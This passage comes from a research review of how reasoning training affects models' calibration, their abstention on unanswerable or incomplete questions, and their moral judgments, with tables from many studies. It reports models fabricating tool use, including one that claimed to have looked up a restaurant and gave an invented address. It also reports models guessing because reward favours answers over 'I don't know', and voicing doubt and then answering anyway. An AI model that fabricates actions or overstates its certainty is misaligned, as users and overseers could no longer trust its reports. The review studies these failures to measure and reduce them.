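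The skill carried over to some other kinds of reasoning. On a set of logic puzzles, AUROC rose from 0.777 for the distilled model to 0.876 for Skywork. FreshQA, which tests knowledge of changing facts, is a partial exception among factual benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.732 for the ordinary Qwen model, 0.769 for the distilled one and 0.789 for Skywork. Some FreshQA questions rest on a false premise, which a model may be able to catch by reasoning about the question.

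Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the factual questions a model attempted, and the reasoning models declined to answer far less often than the ordinary ones, so the Qwen figures in the table cover different sets of questions. On the factual questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models attempted, accuracy was about 17% for each, and ECE was 0.591 for the ordinary model, 0.640 for the distilled one and 0.600 for Skywork. So reinforcement learning removed most of the calibration error that imitation had added. Skywork was less accurate on AIME than the distilled model (51.3%, compared with 65.7%), which is odd for a model with more math training and makes its AIME results less certain.

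DeepSeek-R1 did have better calibration on facts than DeepSeek-V3. Its expected calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.191 lower, but its accuracy was only 8.3 points higher, so more than half of the improvement must have come from lower confidence. R1 is much larger than the Qwen models, and its training also covered general topics, so the improvement may not have come from training on math and code.

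The contrast between math and facts may arise because working on a problem reveals how hard it is. Zeng and colleagues found that on science questions, longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in R1. If a model has tried three approaches without success, those failures are evidence that its answer may be wrong. But a model may produce a wrong date as easily as a right one, and nothing in the trace would then distinguish them.

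### Asking for a second look

Models may state their confidence more accurately if they are asked to review it. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model the question and the first copy's reasoning and answer. The second copy could not change the answer, only state how likely it was to be right. In one case, the question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The first copy reasoned from Serra's age and early career and answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the right answer was 1969. The second copy pointed out that this reasoning relied on biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%.

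This check worked even though no one recalled the right date. It examined how the first copy reached its answer, and a trace full of guesses is evidence that the model can't recall the date. So a review of a factual answer can use the trace as well as the model's memory, provided the trace accurately shows where the answer came from.

The researchers tried three prompts on the harder benchmarks. The table shows the change in ECE, averaged over Claude, R1 and o3-mini.

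| Prompt | StrategyQA | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think about the trace | fell | fell | rose |
| Find flaws in the trace | fell | fell | fell |
| Find flaws, without seeing the first confidence | rose slightly | fell | fell |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA when asked to find flaws, while Claude's calibration worsened. The share of Claude's confidences between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. It answered one chemistry question wrongly with 90% confidence, then raised its confidence to 95% under all three prompts, including the two that asked it to find flaws.

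Lower ECE after a request for flaws is only weak evidence that the models found any. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer on a test where 35% of its answers are right. If the request makes it lower every confidence by 20 points, ECE falls from 0.55 to 0.35, but the model is no better at telling which answers are wrong. The same reduction would worsen calibration on a test where the model is usually right, and the strictest prompt did raise ECE slightly on StrategyQA.

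A neutral request seems to have the opposite effect on hard factual questions. Zeng and colleagues asked models to answer, then to evaluate their confidence in a second turn. On SimpleQA, this raised expected calibration error (ECE) for all five reasoning models and lowered it for all three ordinary ones. R1's ECE changed the most, rising from 0.324 to 0.551. On FreshQA, the same procedure lowered ECE for every model except R1. These results don't suggest that training on reasoning makes a model dependable at reviewing what it remembers. What the prompt asks for and which questions it concerns can affect stated confidence more than whether the answer is right.

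### Why rewarding only correctness can inflate confidence

Ordinary RLVR doesn't penalize overconfidence, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLVR encourages it. Training increases the total probability of right responses, and a model can maximize that total by putting all its probability on a single right response. The model may then be just as certain on a similar problem where that kind of response is wrong.

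Their proof is weaker than they state. It shows that putting all the probability on one response earns the highest possible reward, but spreading it over several correct responses would earn just as much. In practice, the probability is still likely to concentrate, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whichever correct responses it happens to write.

Stated confidence can rise in a similar way, because training gives the words "95% confident" the same credit as the rest of the response. If a model states high confidence slightly more often when it is right, training will tend to reinforce high confidence in general. The gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers could then shrink as both move toward 100%.

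Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math with GRPO, in a mode without a separate reasoning trace. They measured the model's confidence both from the probabilities it gave its own tokens and from the number it stated. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The table gives averages over five math benchmarks.

| Confidence from | Stage | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
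|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before training | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After training | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated number | Before training | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated number | After training | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell, which seems to contradict the claim that training made calibration worse. But accuracy had risen by 11 points. If the stated confidence was too high throughout, it averaged about 90% before training and 95% afterwards, so confidence rose and accuracy simply rose faster. Ma, Wen and colleagues therefore also calculated an error that covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. With token probabilities, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (This is higher than the ECE after training, so they must have averaged it over the answers in those bins only.)

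The fall in AUROC is more worrying, because better answers don't automatically lower AUROC. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, even in math. Skywork's AUROC on AIME rose after broadly similar training. One difference is that Skywork writes long traces before stating its confidence, so it has more evidence to judge from. If this explains the contrast, long reasoning helps a model judge its answer mainly when the reasoning can expose an error.

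### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

Developers can reward calibration directly by subtracting the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The expected penalty is smallest when c = p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. A model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and it can't gain by deliberately giving a bad answer with low confidence.

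A method called RLCR uses this reward. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, extended it by having the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. They also added a penalty that grows with the difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math and tested it on three sets of factual questions: SimpleQA, TriviaQA, and NQ-Open, which consists of real search queries. The table shows the averages.

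| Training on math | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| RLVR | 40.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 40.2 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 41.2 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Ordinary RLVR left calibration on facts unchanged. With the confidence penalty, ECE fell by more than half, although the training contained no factual questions. Calibration therefore carries over from math to facts when the reward includes this penalty. But most of the improvement was a general reduction in confidence, and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones remained close to chance. Stating 41% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.24, better than RL-ARC's 0.27.

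Qwen2.5-7B's confidence wasn't much better at separating correct from incorrect answers on math, where its AUROC after RL-ARC was 0.60. Qwen3-8B had more skill to transfer. With RL-ARC, its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.83 on math, but on a mixture of factual and other reasoning tasks it reached 0.69, only slightly above the initial 0.65. Ordinary RLVR raised its AUROC on math to 0.66 but lowered it to 0.55 on the other tasks, where ECE also rose from 0.34 to 0.48.

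### Confidence levels that a model never tries

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, suggest why a confidence penalty doesn't have a larger effect. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes, so a model that almost never states 20% confidence has little chance to learn that 20% would have received a higher reward.

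They also derived this effect mathematically. Let π be the probability that the model states a particular confidence, u the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all the confidences it might state. The push that training gives to that confidence is

π × (u − J)

If the model states a particular confidence only once in a thousand responses, training barely reinforces it, even if its reward would be much better than average. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence still varied too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math benchmark than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

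Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each math problem 50 times. The target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 80% for its right responses and 30% for its wrong ones. The researchers balance the examples so that every target value appears equally often, and the model learns the reasoning only from right responses.

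The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on math. The "other tasks" are eight benchmarks. Four of them (PopQA, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and WebQuestions) consist of short factual questions, and the rest involve combining facts, reading a passage or solving logic puzzles.

| Training | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Other tasks ECE | Other tasks AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
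| RLVR | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Ordinary RLVR on math raised calibration error on other tasks, as in Lee and Lee's tests of the same model. This conflicts with the improvement in Skywork on SimpleQA, so RLVR's effect on factual calibration probably depends on the starting model and the training recipe. Training that rewarded calibration helped in both studies.

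On tasks other than math, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but made the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Combining CalibSFT with RLCR improved both measures, but AUROC rose by only 0.056 on these tasks, compared with 0.144 on math. The 0.056 is an average that includes reasoning tasks, so the gain on purely factual questions could be smaller or larger.

Wang and colleagues do give separate results for NQ-Open with a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B. Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered its ECE from 0.383 to 0.228, but AUROC only went from 0.769 to 0.771. On the three math benchmarks they tested, AUROC rose by 0.041 to 0.049. Even without CalibSFT, the model's confidence separated the search questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong fairly well, and much better than the near-chance average for Qwen2.5-7B. Better calibration training on math lowered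 the model's stated confidence in its factual answers but did almost nothing to improve that separation.

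## Unanswerable questions and missing knowledge

Sometimes a check should lead the model not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. After a good check, the model would ask for the weight. Other questions are complete, but the model doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

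A model can check for a missing premise by listing what the calculation needs and looking for each item in the prompt. This test is as independent as substituting a root into an equation. Missing knowledge doesn't show up as a gap in the prompt, so the model has to check its answer using the same memory that produced it. If training on math teaches a checking skill that transfers, we would therefore expect it to help more with missing premises than with missing knowledge.

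### Why ordinary training favors a guess

RLVR gives a model no reason to abstain. A guess with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, has a higher average reward than "I don't know".

In GRPO, "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer if another attempt at the problem succeeds, and zero advantage if none does. Training can therefore discourage abstention but never encourage it.

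Kalai and colleagues point out that under the scoring most benchmarks use, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its doubts. Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a random guess among MMLU's four options earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c, a guess earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only when

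p > c / (1 + c)

A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. With c = 1, answering raises the expected score if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right would gain 0.2 points on average by answering when c = 1 and lose 0.6 when c = 3. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index with c = 1 on which only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 would have done at least as well by never answering.

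### Questions with a missing premise

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They distinguish six kinds:

- questions with no known answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about recent events, where the model's knowledge may be out of date
- questions whose answer depends on personal views
- questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight
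- questions that leave unclear what the user wants.

They measured how often models abstained on these questions. Abstaining included saying "I don't know", pointing out a missing detail, or expressing uncertainty. A small Llama model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models (s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1) with the ordinary models they were developed from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also did worse on math, where checking should work best. For some of the math questions, the researchers had deleted everything before the final question of a word problem. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

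Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention didn't improve on one set of altered math problems and got worse on another.

Both reasoning models learned by imitating traces, so the 24% doesn't measure the effect of RLVR. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because it is an open model with a released version from each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined after RLVR, which trained the model on math and checkable instructions.

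The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the traces as well as the answers, so the models often voiced doubt and then answered anyway. But it also found more doubt about questions that did have an answer, especially in s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait". Much of this doubt therefore seems to reflect the checking habit. Some of it may reflect real detection of unanswerable questions, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain.

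### Invented tools after training on school math

Training on math can also make a model worse at recognizing what it can't do. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimpleToolHalluBench, a benchmark of requests that require a software tool the model doesn't have. It covers 296 tools in two settings, one where the model has no tools and one where it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. When asked to look up a restaurant with a nonexistent tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

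Before further training, this model invented or misused tools in 34.8% of responses when it had none and in 54.7% when it had an irrelevant one. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on GSM8K, whose school math problems don't involve tools. Both rates rose as its math improved. This is harmful transfer, because what the model learned from math made it more likely to fabricate elsewhere.

The model may have learned to produce an answer every time because every GSM8K problem has one. Yin, Sha and colleagues consider reasoning itself a more important cause. They base this on a second experiment, in which they trained the same model to use tools, with and without reasoning before each call.

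| Training | Hallucinates with no tool (%) | Hallucinates with irrelevant tool (%) | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The version with reasoning invented tools far more often, but it had also improved far more in training, gaining 0.23 on tool tasks compared with 0.06 for the other version. The difference in invented tools may therefore partly reflect how much each version had learned. Comparing the two at equal scores would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more.

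Other reasoning models showed increases too, though some were small. With no tools, the rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for R1. For Kimi K2, it was 1.0% in the ordinary version and 4.4% in the reasoning version, or about 3 and 13 of the 296 requests. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more requests. With an irrelevant tool, the increase was larger, from 36.2% to 56.8%, but the instructions in that setting explained how to call tools and didn't mention that the model could decline.

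Simple remedies worked poorly on the model that had learned tool use with reasoning. An explicit instruction not to use unavailable tools lowered its rate of doing so only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest responses over fabricated ones lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered its score on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Whether reasoning models get more facts wrong

In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (also known as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on three hallucination benchmarks. The reasoning models produced more hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. For example, on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of the questions truthfully, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, answered 45.2% truthfully.

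Only two of the six pairs involved large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four reasoning models had learned by imitating R1, and some of their scores are hard to believe. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing should give 50%. Unreadable answers are a likely cause, as in Huan and colleagues' results. Li and Ng also report a counterexample from outside the six pairs, in which OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

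Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, for three reasons:

- When right answers are rare, most attempts teach the model nothing and an occasional success causes a large update. Relative to the square of the average update, the variance is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time.
- The model has to keep its output varied in order to find right answers, and varied output contains more false statements.
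- A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change.

The argument about repeated wrong answers explains why errors persist, but not why training would add new ones, because a model that gets no training signal doesn't change. It also attributes errors to too little variety, while the previous argument attributes them to too much. The simpler point that training rewards guessing explains errors on questions outside the training data more directly than either argument.

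Their remedy adds a reward for each sentence of reasoning that a supplied source supports and a penalty for each that it contradicts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 math problems and 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia passages, and its HaluEval score rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The training included factual questions, so the gain isn't transfer from math. It also tested the model's factual claims independently, which math training can't do.

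Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that the effect of reasoning training on factual accuracy depends on the training pipeline. They asked models factual questions without letting them look anything up, and compared each reasoning model with an ordinary or base version. The table shows the range of accuracy changes in percentage points.

| How the reasoning model was trained | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
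|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models with the complete pipeline improved on both benchmarks. But finished products such as R1 also learned from general data and preferences, and the Qwen3-32B comparison was between its two modes, not before and after training. The largest declines may not reflect lost knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that models trained with only one of the two stages tended to get stuck repeating a flawed line of thought. Those trained only with reinforcement learning also gave final answers that didn't match their reasoning.

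DeepSeek-V3 and R1 appear in both studies, with opposite results. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) treat the effect of a complete pipeline as an open debate in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. The results may conflict partly because of what the studies measured. Accuracy on factual questions counts a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same way, so it can rise along with hallucination. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions right, gets 35 wrong and abstains on 40. If it answers every question after training and gets 29 right and 71 wrong, its accuracy has risen by four points, but it gives about twice as many wrong answers.

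*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports that V3 declined to answer 31.2% of the unanswerable questions in the Abstain-QA benchmark, while R1 declined 9.1%. Yao and colleagues note that OpenAI has also reported more hallucination in its o3 model than in the earlier o1.

### Setting a reward for "I don't know"

Developers can reward abstention directly. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining earns r, answering pays when p − (1 − p) > r, or

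p > (1 + r) / 2

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models with different values of r on four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" as a fifth choice. The last column of the table is for Granite-3.3-2B, and the three before it are for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Break-even chance (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Granite abstained (%) |
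|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 50 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 100.0 |

The models behaved roughly as the calculation predicts. At r = −0.5, even a random guess among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, Granite, which got fewer than half of the questions right before training, abstained every time. Qwen was more selective, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 61% at the lowest reward to 82% at the highest, although the test set had only about 100 questions.

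The reward can't work if the model never abstains. On open-ended math problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, and it never did after training with r = −0.25. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with confidence levels that a model rarely gives.

### Learning to notice a missing premise

Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they call Abstain-R1, to abstain and explain what information is missing. It first imitated 4,600 examples, then went through reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Leaving aside a reward for formatting, the rewards were:

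| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

On an answerable question, "I don't know" gets a lower reward than a wrong answer. Training with this reward therefore teaches the model to notice when a question is missing information, but discourages it from admitting that it doesn't know an answer.

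The table compares the model before and after training. Abstain-Test uses the same kinds of questions as the training data, while the other two benchmarks were new to the model.

| Benchmark | Abstains on unanswerable (%) | Abstains on answerable (%) | Accuracy on answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4 → 68.1 | 18.8 → 20.4 | 48.8 → 57.2 |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0 → 40.1 | 15.3 → 16.8 | 52.9 → 53.3 |
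| SelfAware | 82.3 → 91.4 | – | – |

Before training, the model abstained more often on the answerable questions in Abstain-Test than on the unanswerable ones. After training, it distinguished the two kinds fairly well, and its *coverage*, the share of answerable questions it attempted, fell only from 81.2% to 79.6%. Some of this skill transferred to the new benchmarks, but the gains there were about a sixth as large. Liang and colleagues don't report abstention on answerable questions for SelfAware, so the gain on that benchmark could come from the model abstaining more often in general.

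The model may not have needed much new skill to abstain. Five worked examples in the prompt, including one unanswerable question, raised the original model's abstention rate on Abstain-Test's unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%, though its abstention rate on answerable questions also rose, to 23.2%.

The version trained without unanswerable questions answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, ten points more than Abstain-R1, but abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. So practice on complete problems improved its answers but didn't teach it to notice missing premises.

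### Learning to admit missing knowledge

*REIN*, a method from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), rewards a model for admitting that it can't answer a complete question. The model reasons its way to a draft answer, writes a reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and then either answers or abstains. One reward depends on whether the reflection is right about the draft. Another is based on 16 attempts at the same question, and gives abstaining a reward of -1 if at least one attempt is right and +1 if none is.

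Huang, Yu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model with supervised learning, then used only GSM8K for reinforcement learning. They tested it on harder math and on two benchmarks outside math, StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and, for comparison, a version trained with the reflection reward but no reward for abstaining.

| Benchmark | Right with reflection reward only (%) | Right with REIN (%) | REIN's coverage (%) | REIN's accuracy when it answers (%) |
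|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.2 | 85.0 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 51.2 | 50.9 | 83.5 | 61.0 |
| StrategyQA | 70.3 | 69.2 | 90.8 | 76.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.1 | 80.9 | 93.5 | 86.5 |

Training with the reflection reward improved error detection on new subjects. On StrategyQA, the trained model endorsed 17.5% of its wrong drafts when it reflected on them, compared with 38.0% for the base model. But without a reward for abstaining, it still answered every question despite this improvement.

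With the added reward, the model abstained selectively, even outside math. On StrategyQA, it gave 8.1 points fewer wrong answers and only 1.1 points fewer right ones. That difference is surprisingly large for yes-or-no questions, because a model that could tell its answer was wrong could give the other one. The two versions were trained separately, so part of the difference may come from REIN giving better answers to some of the questions it attempted. On ARC-Challenge, the same comparison for Llama-3.1-8B was less favorable, with 2.4 points fewer wrong answers and 2.6 points fewer right ones.

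Using three rounds of reflection instead of one made the model too cautious. Its coverage on GSM8K fell from 93.8% to 88.4%, and the share of questions it got right fell from 85.0% to 77.9%.

All four benchmarks contain only answerable questions, so these results apply to missing knowledge but not to missing premises. Testing the math-trained model on AbstentionBench would show whether learning to admit ignorance also helps it notice incomplete questions.

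## Ethical judgments with reasoning switched on and off

Ethical judgments have no agreed answer key, so researchers testing whether reasoning improves them measure substitutes for correctness. The table shows four of these substitutes and how a model with bad judgment could still do well on each.

| Substitute | What a useful check would do | How a bad judge could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on reworded cases | Recognize that both descriptions fit the same act | Approve of everything |
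| Same verdict when an irrelevant detail changes, such as race | Catch the influence of the detail | Treat everyone equally badly |
| Relevant considerations covered | Find a person or consequence that the first answer omitted | List everything and weigh it badly |
| Action matches stated judgment | Compare the planned action with the judgment | Act faithfully on a bad judgment |

If a model condemns a theft by an immigrant but excuses the same theft by a citizen, and nationality is irrelevant, at least one verdict must be wrong. Inconsistent verdicts therefore give a minimum number of errors, but the actual number may be higher because a model can also make the same mistake every time.

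A good check can reduce consistency. Suppose a model judges a harmful lie acceptable in two differently worded versions of a case. While checking its answer to one version, it identifies someone the lie would hurt and changes its verdict. It now gives one wrong verdict instead of two, but its verdicts no longer agree.

Some changes to a case should also change the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give the example of a law-abiding person who would smuggle illegal medicine for their own child but not for a stranger. They added details like this to dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to choose that option, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. People's answers shifted in the same direction, so the models' shifts aren't obviously errors. Turning on reasoning made only a marginal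 difference.

### Comparing each model with itself

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios with reasoning off ("instant") and on ("thinking"). The scenarios included variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by causing one death, and current issues such as predictive policing. Ten cases came in two wordings, and ten came in three versions that differed only in a demographic detail.

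Each model answered every scenario three times with reasoning on and three times with it off. Each time, it gave a yes-or-no moral verdict and chose a label for the ethical framework behind that verdict, such as utilitarian (judging actions by their consequences) or deontological (judging them by duties and rules). Madur then compared the majority answers in the two modes.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed (%) | Framework changed (%) | Demographic cases with inconsistent verdicts (of 10) |
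|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 | 9 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6 | 11 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 | 10 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8 | 19 | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9 | 15 | 2 → 1 |

Verdicts rarely differed between the two modes. Framework labels differed more often in every model, and Madur concludes that reasoning more often relabels the rationale than changes the verdict. But labels also varied when a model answered the same question three times in the same mode. Depending on the model and mode, the three answers differed in label on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and in verdict on up to 7. Some of the changes in the table would therefore probably have occurred without reasoning. Comparing two sets of instant answers would show how many.

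The demographic results look encouraging, but the changes are very small. Inconsistency fell in three models and rose in none, with DeepSeek becoming consistent on two more cases and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 on one more each. Madur's measure also doesn't show which group received the harsher verdict when a model was inconsistent.

Other research on bias is less favorable to reasoning. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared answers to pairs of cases that differed only in a demographic detail. Reasoning removed some disagreements within pairs but created others that were five times as large per pair. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that reasoning can accumulate social bias, but that simply disabling it made reasoning models perform worse.

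Reasoning didn't improve consistency across rewordings either. Without it, all five models gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten reworded cases. With it, Claude and DeepSeek each fell from ten to nine.

The amount of reasoning differed greatly between models, even though Madur chose a light setting for each. Claude averaged 33 tokens, a sentence or two, which leaves little room for a check, while Qwen3.5 wrote 80 times as much. Gemini's "instant" setting still allowed minimal reasoning. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of each company's setting than about that of a given amount of reasoning. Madur also wrote all the scenarios, and no independent panel of ethicists validated them. Many are classic cases that almost certainly appeared in the models' training data, so some verdicts may be memorized.

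### What agreement between models can show

In instant mode, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on the other 21, which included torture to find a ticking bomb and heritable gene editing. On the 21 disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed in instant mode and 6.7 in thinking mode. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

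If reasoning made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but Madur made roughly 20 comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would lower the threshold to 0.25%.

Choosing the scenarios by their instant-mode verdicts also affects the result. Agreement could only stay the same or fall on the 79 undisputed scenarios, and on four of them one model disagreed with the others after reasoning. Over all 100 scenarios, average agreement rose only slightly, from about 9.0 pairs to 9.1.

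Even a reliable increase in agreement wouldn't establish better judgment. Suppose there is a right answer to each disputed scenario, and each model independently finds it with probability p. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The increase in agreement from 5.4 to 6.7 pairs in ten could mean that the models went from 64% right to 79% right, or from 36% right to 21%.

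The models aren't independent either. They learned from overlapping text, and their developers trained them toward similar ideas of a good answer. Reasoning could bring out these shared influences and increase agreement without making the verdicts better.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found a case where models mostly agree with each other but not with people. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. 67.6% of human participants chose to give it to the patient without that history, while most of the models preferred to decide at random. The models also rated deciding by past behavior as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

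Hosseini and colleagues tested seven of their 12 models with thinking both on and off. In five of the seven, thinking raised the ratings of how responsible the patient was for the behavior, the illness and the loss of the kidney, which brought them closer to human ratings. However, the models' choice of who should get the kidney either stayed the same or moved slightly closer to chance and further from the human answer.

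People disagree about whether past behavior should affect treatment, so the models' choice isn't necessarily a mistake. The choice also reflects the models' own judgment. In most of the traces where a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, it acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. The choice would count as an error that reasoning failed to correct if the standard were agreement with humans, but as a success if the standard were consistency with the model's own principles.

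### Whether explanations match decisions

A model's explanation for a verdict could be a reason that influenced the verdict or a justification produced to fit it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations at least match their verdicts. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one in which a man considers stealing a drug for his dying wife. Judge models sorted the explanations into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, from avoiding punishment to universal principles.

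About 86% of the explanations fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of human responses. Asking the models to reason step by step made no statistically significant difference. The stage of the explanation was strongly associated with the action the model chose (Cramér's V was 0.61, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Some models, however, gave high-stage explanations for choices that Kasat and colleagues classified at a lower stage.

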